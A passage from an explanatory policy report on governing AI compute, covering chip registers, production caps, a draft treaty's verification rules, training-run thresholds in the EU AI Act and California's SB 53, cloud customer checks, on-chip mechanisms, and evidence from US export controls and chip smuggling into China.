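These counts would miss chips from a fab that regulators did not know about. To prevent that, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an international body keep a register of the equipment and materials needed to make advanced chips, sorted into three groups. The first includes EUV machines, their Zeiss optics and Cymer lasers, inspection tools from companies such as KLA, and design software. The second is components and supplies, such as photomasks, photoresists and very pure gases. The third is packaging equipment, including the machines that make HBM. Suppliers would declare each sale, and inspectors would check the declarations at both the supplier and the fab. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as a precedent the American rules on "conflict minerals" such as tin and tungsten, which combine documents, outside audits and central registries.

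ASML is the most important company here, because a fab for the newest chips normally needs its EUV machines. If ASML sold machines without telling the regulators, a government could equip a fab that they did not count. ASML's cooperation would not help with the machines it had already delivered, so inspectors would also have to know where those were.

Koopmanschap and Barten find that six of the eight proposals they compare would track chip production, but only two, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, would control exports of chipmaking equipment. They see no urgent problem today. But if better algorithms let developers train dangerous systems on fewer or simpler chips, a smaller fab could supply them, and tracking TSMC's production would no longer cover every source.

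### The production rules in the draft treaty

The article on chip production in Scher and colleagues' treaty combines several of these steps. Inspectors would track new chips through HBM production, processor fabrication, testing, packaging and server assembly, and then through sale and transfer until they were installed in a declared facility. Wherever tracking was not possible or not yet in place, production of AI chips would stop until the technical body was satisfied. A manufacturer that kept inspectors out would therefore lose the right to make AI chips. The technical body would also oversee plant closures and changes to what a plant makes.

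The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that negotiators would still have to write. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that chip production is harder to monitor than missile production. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants and weigh or sometimes X-ray large vehicles leaving them. Nobody can tell what a chip does by looking at its outside, so inspectors would also need access to production records and production lines.

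The treaty's members could normally sell AI chips to each other, subject to tracking. The treaty's council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve each sale of AI chipmaking equipment, even between members. A bad decision to sell chips would do limited damage because they typically last a few years, whereas a fab could produce chips for many years. Scher and colleagues particularly fear that a country could join the treaty, build its own supply chain with equipment from other members, and then withdraw. The council would therefore weigh the risk that a buyer would leave the treaty or divert the machines. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor equipment.

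The draft's definitions may leave a way around this. Members could freely trade equipment for making advanced chips other than AI chips, but an EUV machine can print both kinds. A country could order machines for a phone-chip fab and switch to AI processors after leaving. Closing the gap would require listing every EUV machine as controlled, whatever its buyer intended to make, which would give the council a say over much of the ordinary chip industry.

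A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender or permanently disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

Scher and colleagues suggest banning all new AI chips if regulators cannot monitor production or stop smuggling. Fewer chips could then be diverted, and the existing stock would shrink as chips wore out. Inspectors would still have to visit the fabs to check that they had shut down or were making only other kinds of chips. The ban would also prevent people from getting new chips for uses the treaty allows, such as running existing models. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a halt is technically feasible, but their analysis leaves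 out legal and commercial obstacles.

### Two versions of a production cap

In the draft treaty, a production cap is only an optional safeguard against stockpiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues want production caps to slow the growth of compute generally and give regulators time to develop safety tests and other controls. Governments would raise or lower the quotas as they learned more about the risks, demand, stockpiles and international tensions.

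One proposed system would require chipmakers to get a licence to produce more than a set number of high-performance chips. A company that exceeded its quota or falsified its figures could be fined, lose its licence, or lose access to lithography machines and design software. Manufacturers would record each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, and inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping records, as drug regulators do when they audit pharmaceutical plants.

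Al Ramiah and colleagues offer two further precedents that show the obstacles a chip quota would face. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, coordinates its members' output, but they have often pumped more than they agreed. Under the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, the government paid farmers to grow less. Chipmakers might want payment too, although a cap would raise the price of each chip they could still sell, as OPEC's quotas are meant to do for oil.

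A cap also needs a suitable unit. If governments limited the number of chips, designers would make each one faster. A limit measured in H100-equivalents would avoid this, but the same quota would allow fewer chips with each new generation. Scher and colleagues address faster chips separately, by restricting research into more powerful or efficient AI chips and into better ways of making them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would define the chips a quota covers by their density, memory speed or results on standard tests.

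### Which limits rest on TSMC and ASML

Production caps, ceilings on holdings and limits on cluster size all restrict hardware, but they depend on different companies.

| Limit | What regulators count | Companies they depend on most | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cap | New chips as they leave the factory | TSMC and the HBM makers, with ASML to keep out new fabs | Chips already sold |
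| Ceiling on holdings | Chips that each party owns or controls | Nvidia and other designers, server makers, cloud companies | Undeclared, smuggled or rented chips |
| Limit on cluster size | Chips that are close together or linked | Data-centre operators, and designers if the chips enforce the limit | Small clusters that train a model together |

A concentrated supply chain helps most with production caps, because a few companies could carry one out and their output is large enough to make it practical to station inspectors at their plants. A cap would work slowly, since everyone who had chips when it began would keep them. A cap that allowed only enough production to replace worn-out chips would keep the total at its starting level indefinitely.

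A ceiling on holdings could constrain companies sooner, but regulators would have to find the chips and establish who controlled them. If the ceiling were 1 million H100-equivalents per company, Google, which has about 5 million, would have to give up about 4 million. It could sell them to smaller companies and rent them back, leaving the world's total unchanged. Regulators would therefore have to count rented capacity too, using information from cloud companies. TSMC could help only with future sales, by refusing to deliver chips for buyers who had reached the ceiling.

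Limits on cluster size initially depend less on the chip supply chain than other limits do. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a version that could be introduced quickly, in which data centres would have to use slow cables or keep groups of chips physically apart, and inspectors would check the wiring. A more robust version would build the limit into the chips, but that would take years of development and the cooperation of designers such as Nvidia. Al Ramiah and colleagues are doubtful about both versions, citing Google DeepMind research in which developers trained a large model with comparable results using about a hundredth of the bandwidth they had previously needed. They conclude that limits on cluster size make sense only alongside rules that track the total compute someone uses. Scher and colleagues' threshold of 16 H100-equivalents only determines which clusters inspectors must visit,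 so it would fail if inspectors could not find those clusters, whatever TSMC and ASML did.

### Whose consent a limit would need

Governments would have to compel or persuade these companies, so a production cap needs the consent of the countries where they operate. Those countries include the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, as well as Germany, where Zeiss makes optics for ASML, and Japan, whose companies supply photoresists, silicon wafers and many of the other machines in advanced fabs. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating AI compute in fewer countries, for example through export controls, would reduce the number of governments whose participation is crucial.

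Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the Chip 4 Alliance (the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) and EU trade officials decide which chips a register should cover. The Netherlands would take part only through the EU. They give the same four countries and the EU as examples of who might set production quotas. Neither list includes China, which has a growing supply chain of its own. A cap that left China out would restrict its competitors and give it a reason to expand its fabs.

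Scher and colleagues' treaty would give China a central role and the other chipmaking countries little formal power. Its council would decide by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a decision. Both would have to agree before ASML could sell a machine for making AI chips to Samsung, though ASML is Dutch and Samsung is South Korean. The council could also limit the output of Taiwanese and South Korean factories. Scher and colleagues expect that it might grow to include countries with particular leverage over AI development, which would fit the Netherlands and South Korea. Those governments would have reason to insist on seats before they signed. If South Korea joined the treaty and later withdrew, it would have to hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment, which is the basis of one of its largest industries.

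Taiwan is a separate difficulty because it cannot easily join a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a solution modeled on its nuclear commitments. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has repeatedly declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan could similarly declare that it would follow an AI treaty and admit inspectors to its fabs, for routine visits and at short notice when another country suspected a violation.

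This arrangement would get inspectors into TSMC's plants but leave some hard questions open. If Taiwan counted as an outsider, the treaty's usual rule would deny it AI chipmaking equipment, and ASML could not supply TSMC's AI production. A special agreement would have to give Taiwan the trading rights of a member. Taiwan would still have no vote on the council, where Beijing, which claims the island as part of China, could block new equipment for TSMC or refuse to raise a cap on its output. The nuclear agreement is also an imperfect precedent, because it covers power stations and research facilities that Taiwan runs for itself. TSMC's fabs hold the confidential designs of Nvidia, Apple and many other customers, who would want a say in what inspectors from rival countries could see.

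## What does a cap on training runs need from clouds, chip designers and developers?

A cap on training runs looks easier to enforce than a limit on chip stocks, because governments only need to know how much computation each run uses. They don't have to count wafers or approve sales of lithography machines. A government with authority over a developer can demand the figures and punish the developer for lying. But when two governments distrust each other, or a developer is prepared to break the law, someone has to check the figures against evidence that the developer cannot easily fake.

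### Laws that use run size as a trigger

The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) take the first approach. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in this category, and the Commission can add smaller models to it.

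SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers above the threshold must publish information about a model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law limits the size of a training run.

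Both laws leave it to the developer to calculate its training compute, since it knows how many chips it used and for how long. Neither law requires anything from Nvidia, TSMC or ASML. A legislature could turn either law's threshold into a cap without involving those companies, because the developer would do the same calculation and stop training at the limit.

The weakness of self-reporting is that developers near a threshold have a reason to undercount. If a run used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate 10% too low would put it below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that the AI Act and the former US executive order lacked practical ways to catch false reports, such as random inspections. California's SB 53, passed later, also depends on developers' own reports, although it protects employees who expose violations. Such laws work best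 on companies with customers, offices and revenue to lose. They would give Washington little information about a secret project in China, or Beijing about one in the United States.

### Customer checks and usage reports by clouds

Cloud companies have records of the developers who rent their chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that these companies check their largest customers much as banks do. A cloud company would confirm who the customer is, ask what the computing power is for and whether the customer will sublet it, and keep records of what it provided or refused. It would also watch for unusually large requests and for signs that a customer who asked for capacity to run a chatbot was training a model.

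Heim and his co-authors found that cloud companies already collect most of the data they would need for verification, because they use it for billing and maintenance. Bills record the type and number of chips and the hours of use, and customers can hardly alter those figures. Many companies also measure power use and traffic between machines. They can use this data to estimate the size and type of a job, but they normally cannot see a customer's code or data, so they cannot check what the customer taught the model.

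A cloud company can calculate only an upper limit on a customer's computation from the bill. If a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at their rated speed. The customer would have used 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% utilisation and about 1.3 × 10²⁵ at 50%, so the same bill could belong to a customer on either side of a 10²⁵ cap. To tell which, the company would need its own technical measurements or the customer's training records.

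Software can also sort jobs by type. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power and network traffic. At that error rate, a cloud company with 1,000 large jobs would mislabel about 50. The users in that research dataset had no reason to disguise their work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites later research that found classifiers are less accurate when people do.

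This method relies on the cloud companies and needs no help from chipmakers. Al Ramiah and colleagues say Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the obvious companies to start with, and would require them to refuse large amounts of compute to anyone they had not verified. But the hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power, and some of them, such as Google, also train leading models, so they would be checking their own use. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover this internal use too, so regulators would have to inspect the cloud companies' own records.

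If one cloud company refuses a customer, the customer can also go to another company or another country. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies share information to detect this, but their scheme would not cover companies that stayed out of it. As the cloud market spreads across more companies, more of them have to take part. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026, though Congress was considering a bill that would allow such regulation. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate the likely effectiveness of these audits as medium, and nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

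### Inspecting clusters and accounting for their time

A rival government would have no reason to believe reports from another country's cloud companies, so it would want to send inspectors. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, while only two have cloud companies check their customers. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them, while most of the technical methods they review would need years of research.

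Counting chips and installing cameras can show inspectors where the chips are, but much less about what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe a system in which a data centre would declare what each chip did, inspectors would check as many of these declarations as they could, and the operator would have to show that the unverified chip time was too little for a prohibited run.

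A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 7 million of them, the other 200,000 would allow at most 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the cap of 10²⁴ proposed by Scher and colleagues. But if the same gap appeared every month, it would add up to 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, more than eight times that cap but still within a cap of 10²⁵. Confirming 97% of chip-hours would therefore be enough to enforce the higher cap but not the lower one.

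Operators could also make prohibited work harder by limiting the rate at which data enters and leaves a group of chips, an approach Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow connection to the outside. That connection is fast enough to send text to users, but too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code.

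If these checks left doubts, the operator could switch the chips off under supervision. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for this, and it is a large part of why Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control declared sites. A shutdown also stops permitted work, such as running existing models, so better verification mainly serves to keep chips available for that work. These methods require data-centre operators and host governments to grant access, but need little help from chip designers.

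### Re-running declared work

Inspectors can check an entry in the accounts by repeating part of the work. Much of the research on this goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model during training, and that developers keep enough records for an inspector to confirm how they produced each snapshot. He also proposed monitoring the chip supply chain, so that nobody could train on chips that inspectors did not know about. Supporters of run caps therefore recognised early on that they would need to count chips.

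Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper largely by researchers at the RAND Corporation, describe how two rival states might do this. The inspected party, which they call the Prover, declares its code, data and intermediate results. The inspecting party, the Verifier, picks segments of the training run at random, repeats them on separate chips and compares the results. It needs to repeat only a few. If a developer falsified a share *f* of the segments and inspectors repeated *n* of them, then

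chance of missing every false segment = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the segments are false and 60 are repeated, the chance of catching none of the false ones is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%, assuming every false segment fails the test. Baker and colleagues warn that a Prover may be able to construct convincing records of work it never did, and they list better tests for such records as an open problem.

The developer also has to be sure that inspectors will not steal its model. Baker and colleagues suggest a small, jointly guarded cluster. The Verifier would supply and run the machines, while the Prover would control what information left the building, ideally little more than whether the test had succeeded. The Verifier would probably want the same type of chip that the Prover used, although it might not trust the manufacturer. Emulating the chip on other hardware would avoid this problem, but one expert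 they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times. Re-running therefore relies mainly on the developer, which has to hand over its most valuable secrets, and to a lesser extent on the chip designer, but not on TSMC.

Re-running declared work cannot show what else the chips did. Baker and colleagues propose measuring power use from outside the chips to check whether it fits the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues tested how much this would help, using Nvidia A100s, an older model than the H100, and assuming the operator was trying to deceive inspectors. In the worst case, inspectors using only power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. Re-running the declared work and placing other restrictions on the operator reduced it to 5.9%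 at best.

Even 5.9% of a large cluster's compute can exceed a cap. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform up to 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and 5.9% of that is about 1.8 × 10²⁶. If the A100 result carried over, inspectors of such a cluster could rule out a secret run above a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but they could not rule out one 18 times a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Inspectors might do better if they also recorded the traffic between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to do this, but offers only a schematic design. Baker and colleagues note that recording all the traffic between AI chips would require changes to hardware that chip designers build into the chips or next to them, so Nvidia would again have to be involved.

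### Mechanisms built into chips

A chip could also keep records of its own activity. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. Some also offer Confidential Computing, which runs an agreed program on encrypted data so that neither party can see the other's secrets. Baker and colleagues describe how chips with these features could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. Chips could also be built to slow down or stop unless they regularly received a digital licence, which would make an undeclared cluster useless even if no one found it.

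Only the chip designers can build these features in. Nvidia matters most because it sells most of the world's AI computing power, but a system that left out Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei would have large gaps. Concentration among designers helps adoption, since a few companies could equip nearly all new chips, but it helps less with trust. Chinese inspectors would have to believe that an American company had not added a secret way around the controls, and American inspectors would have the same worry about Huawei. Inspectors on both sides might also want proof that the factory had made the chip to the agreed design, which would involve TSMC.

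Parts of this already work. Developers have released a limited version of the signed certificates as open-source software. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, that used Confidential Computing for safety tests. The parties in that pilot were cooperating, and it is far harder to secure chips against a hostile government that physically holds them. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.

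Designers usually cannot repair flaws in a chip's hardware after it leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre processors Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. It may be quicker to add a secure processor beside each existing chip and seal both in an enclosure that disables the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

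### How many missing chips each cap can tolerate

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that declared clusters do no other large jobs, and that there are no undeclared clusters. They add that a violator will choose the task that inspectors do worst, so a system is about as strong as its weakest part. Clouds, developers and data-centre operators can help with the first three tasks. For the fourth, inspectors need to know where the chips are, so a cap on training runs depends on the same records as a limit on chip stocks.

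The lower the cap, the fewer unaccounted chips one party needs to exceed it. One H100 running at 30% utilisation performs about 9.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, so dividing each cap by that figure gives the number of unaccounted H100-equivalents one party would need to reach it in a year. The table compares these numbers with the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025, and adds what Koopmanschap and Barten found about sites of each size.

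| Run size | Unaccounted H100-equivalents that would exceed it in a year | Share of all sold by end of 2025 | What a single site of that size looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 107,000 | 1 in 190 | Draws about 100 megawatts and is hard to conceal |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,700 | 1 in 1,900 | Draws about 10 megawatts, near the limit of reliable satellite detection |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,070 | 1 in 19,000 | Has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
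| 10²⁴ FLOP | 107 | 1 in 190,000 | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Enforcing the loosest caps in the debate, at 10²⁷ FLOP, depends mostly on finding large buildings. A government can notice a site that uses as much electricity as a small city without Nvidia's sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed the four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their detection limit rests on this single analysis. They also think inspectors could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner took trouble to hide it, so even a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP leaves only a small margin against a determined state.

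A violator needs about fourteen eight-chip servers to exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Satellites will not find them, and their power use looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses. Inspectors would have to know what happened to nearly every chip, so they would need the same sales records and factory counts as for a stock limit. Human sources would also be less useful. Baker and colleagues put some hope in whistleblowers because large projects employ many people, counting 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A fourteen-server site could have so few staff that its owner could select each one.

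The public record falls far short of this standard. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that researchers cannot trace about a million chips. If one party held them all, it could perform 9.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, over nine times the loosest cap. These chips probably belong to many owners, and governments could trace far more of them than researchers can. But a census would have to be almost perfect to guarantee that nobody had 107 spare chips.

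The numbers in the table are sensitive to the assumptions. A party would need half as many chips if it either waited two years or achieved 60% utilisation. Training time matters most for an agreement meant to last decades, because a run cap does not forbid slow training, and a small hidden stock of chips can eventually exceed any cap if the chips keep working.

A reasonable objection is that this comparison shows when someone could break the rule, which may be long before they could build anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap partly because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. If the danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, a party with 107 hidden chips would be a hundred times short of it after a year, and inspectors could tolerate around 10,000 missing chips. The objection weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms kept up their historical threefold gain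 each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP four years from now would achieve as much as a run of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft treaty would restrict research into better algorithms for this reason, and whether the cap can tolerate missing chips depends heavily on whether those restrictions work.

Baker and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by limiting their methods to large projects, which they define as thousands of chips running for several months. For example, 2,000 H100s at 30% utilisation would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, which is above the draft treaty's cap. Their methods therefore suit a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP or more much better. They also accept that verification probably cannot prevent runs of a fixed size indefinitely as chips and algorithms improve.

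### The 16-chip rule

The draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is based on the same arithmetic. A cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP even at full 16-bit speed, and almost seven years at 30% utilisation, by which time many of the chips would probably have failed. So inspectors can ignore a single cluster of this size without much risk to the cap.

By the same test, if two years at full speed is slow enough, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow unmonitored clusters of 160 chips, and a cap of 10²⁷ would allow 16,000. Satellites can usually find sites with 16,000 chips unless the owner hides them. A strict cap therefore needs many more inspections as well as a better count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power use of about 100 H100s.

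The rule also depends on small clusters staying separate. Seven clusters of 16 chips each could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within a year at 30% utilisation if they trained one model together. Under the treaty's definition they would count as a single cluster and need monitoring, but inspectors would have to discover that they were connected.

### Training across many sites

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips partly because developers can split a training run among distant data centres. The researchers expect large runs to stay in a few large data centres without a cap, but a cap would give violators a reason to spread them out. Inspectors might want to exclude sites too small for a prohibited run, but several sites of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres if they expect well-equipped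 states to violate the cap.

Splitting a run across companies also makes it harder to measure. A cloud company that hosts a tenth of a run sees only that tenth, so its report may be accurate even if the whole run exceeds the cap. Regulators would have to know which jobs belonged to the same model and add up the reports from different companies. Limits on the speed of outside connections would help less if developers found ways to train with little communication, a trend that made Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt limits on cluster size. Counting chips remains useful for a run cap, as for a stock limit, however a developer arranges them, because the total computation still depends on the number of chips and how long they run.

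### Computation after the main run

A cap also needs a definition of a run. Developers usually pre-train a model on a very large body of data, then improve it through further training on selected examples or through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each stage, each is below a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, but together they exceed it. California's law counts later modifications toward the original run's total, and the EU threshold is also cumulative. The draft treaty has a separate, lower limit for further training of older models.

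A cap on cumulative training compute is easy to write into law but harder for an outsider to check. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies can probably recognise large pre-training and inference jobs. Reinforcement learning mixes the two, because the model produces many answers before the developer adjusts it, and a developer may spread the work over months and several clusters. Inspectors would need a record of each model's history to know which jobs to add together. They could get one by re-running samples of the work or collecting signed certificates from the chips, but only if developers or chip designers cooperate.

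A cap on training runs also leaves out the computation spent on inference. Some models give better answers when they do more calculation for each question, so a developer can improve a system's performance after training has ended. Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may have to cover both inference and further training in the future. To monitor inference, inspectors would need to know about every copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, inside a secure data centre and monitoring that centre closely. This would make the operators of those data centres at least as important to enforcement as the developers.

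## What have export controls shown about enforcing rules through a few firms?

No government has yet capped AI chip production or the size of training runs. The closest test of such limits is the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) reports that the Netherlands and Japan restricted their own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment in 2023. Like the proposed limits, these controls work through Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and a few other companies.

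China never agreed to the controls, so American officials have no right to inspect Chinese data centres, and Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that US law bars. An agreed limit would be easier to enforce in that respect, but harder in another, because it would restrict how many chips the world makes and the controls do not. If Nvidia may not sell a chip to a Chinese company, it can sell the same chip to an American one, but under a production cap it would lose the sale.

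Export controls and caps on training runs also have different standards of success. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the controls as a way to make competition at the largest scale too expensive for China, and says a perfect embargo was never the goal. A few hundred thousand smuggled chips may be tolerable by that standard, but they would not be under a strict cap on training runs.

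### What the controls kept out of China

The restriction on EUV machines has held. Kwang and Lee reported in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that China still had no access to them in 2026. Chinese fabs rely on DUV machines, which need more steps to print the same pattern and so tend to produce more faulty chips. The most advanced chip made in China in late 2025, a Huawei phone processor from the foundry SMIC, performed about as well as the processor in a leading Android phone from three years earlier. Chinese companies have reportedly begun to mass-produce their own immersion DUV machines, but these can't replace EUV machines.

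China also has far fewer AI chips than the United States, and the gap is much wider in computing power than in the number of chips. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 American developers would have access to 14.3 million AI chips and China would have about 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. China's total comprised 2.7 million Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million Huawei chips, and excluded smuggled chips. By the ownership estimates given earlier, seven American companies held computing power equal to 15.7 million H100s and China held 1.12 million, a ratio of 14 to one.

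The ratios differ so much because many of China's chips are slow. Nvidia designed one of them, the H20, to stay within the US rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025, and that these were equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s.

American companies would probably lead even without controls, since they have spent more on data centres. But smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, and few buyers would pay that if they could order from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the equipment controls make it more expensive for China to produce chips in the quantities that leading developers need. Chinese chips also have weaker software, so Chinese developers prefer Western ones when they can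 get them.

The controls on fabrication failed in at least one important case, when TSMC made processors for another company that ended up in Huawei's AI chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts both TSMC and SMIC among the makers of Huawei's Ascend chips. It cites Reuters reports that TSMC alerted the US government to a possible violation in October 2024, and that a US investigation could end in a fine of $1 billion or more. Some of the Huawei chips that CSIS lists as domestic production were therefore probably made partly in Taiwan. Because TSMC dominates chipmaking, the order went to a company that had to follow the rules, but TSMC still needed to know who the real customer was to apply them.

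US rules now place more of the burden of enforcement on chip manufacturers. If a designer is not on an approved list, fabs and packaging companies must presume that its advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. A November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to rebut that presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

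### Smuggled chips

Large-scale chip smuggling seems to have begun after Washington tightened its export controls in October 2023. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House committee that there was no public evidence of it before then, but that his industry sources said large operations were under way by early 2024.

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its simulation extrapolated from cases in the press, some involving small resellers and others large purchases by cloud companies. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. As a rough check, CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data patchy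 and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or left legitimate channels, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this sum to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle in a year and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate had a median of 660,000, about 3% of world AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

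| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | Taken from CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well but are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its model of the grey market from CNAS, including its assumptions about how many chips each seller handles.

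The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips are detected, with a median of 25%, a figure it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the chips in the allegations did reach China, the total smuggled would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at a rate of 10%.

Two cases account for about 250,000 of the 280,000 H100-equivalents. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but specify only $510 million worth as having reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved in court that the other 50,000 went to China. Nvidia could still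 compare its sales with the chips at a customer's sites, and a chip census would require the same comparison for every large owner.

Customs records provide a way to check for chip smuggling without relying on allegations. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips but doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

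### Chips rented abroad

Smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, and data centres there rented computing capacity to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this to a gap in the rules. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not say whether that covered a Chinese company that only rented time on them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to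 the user.

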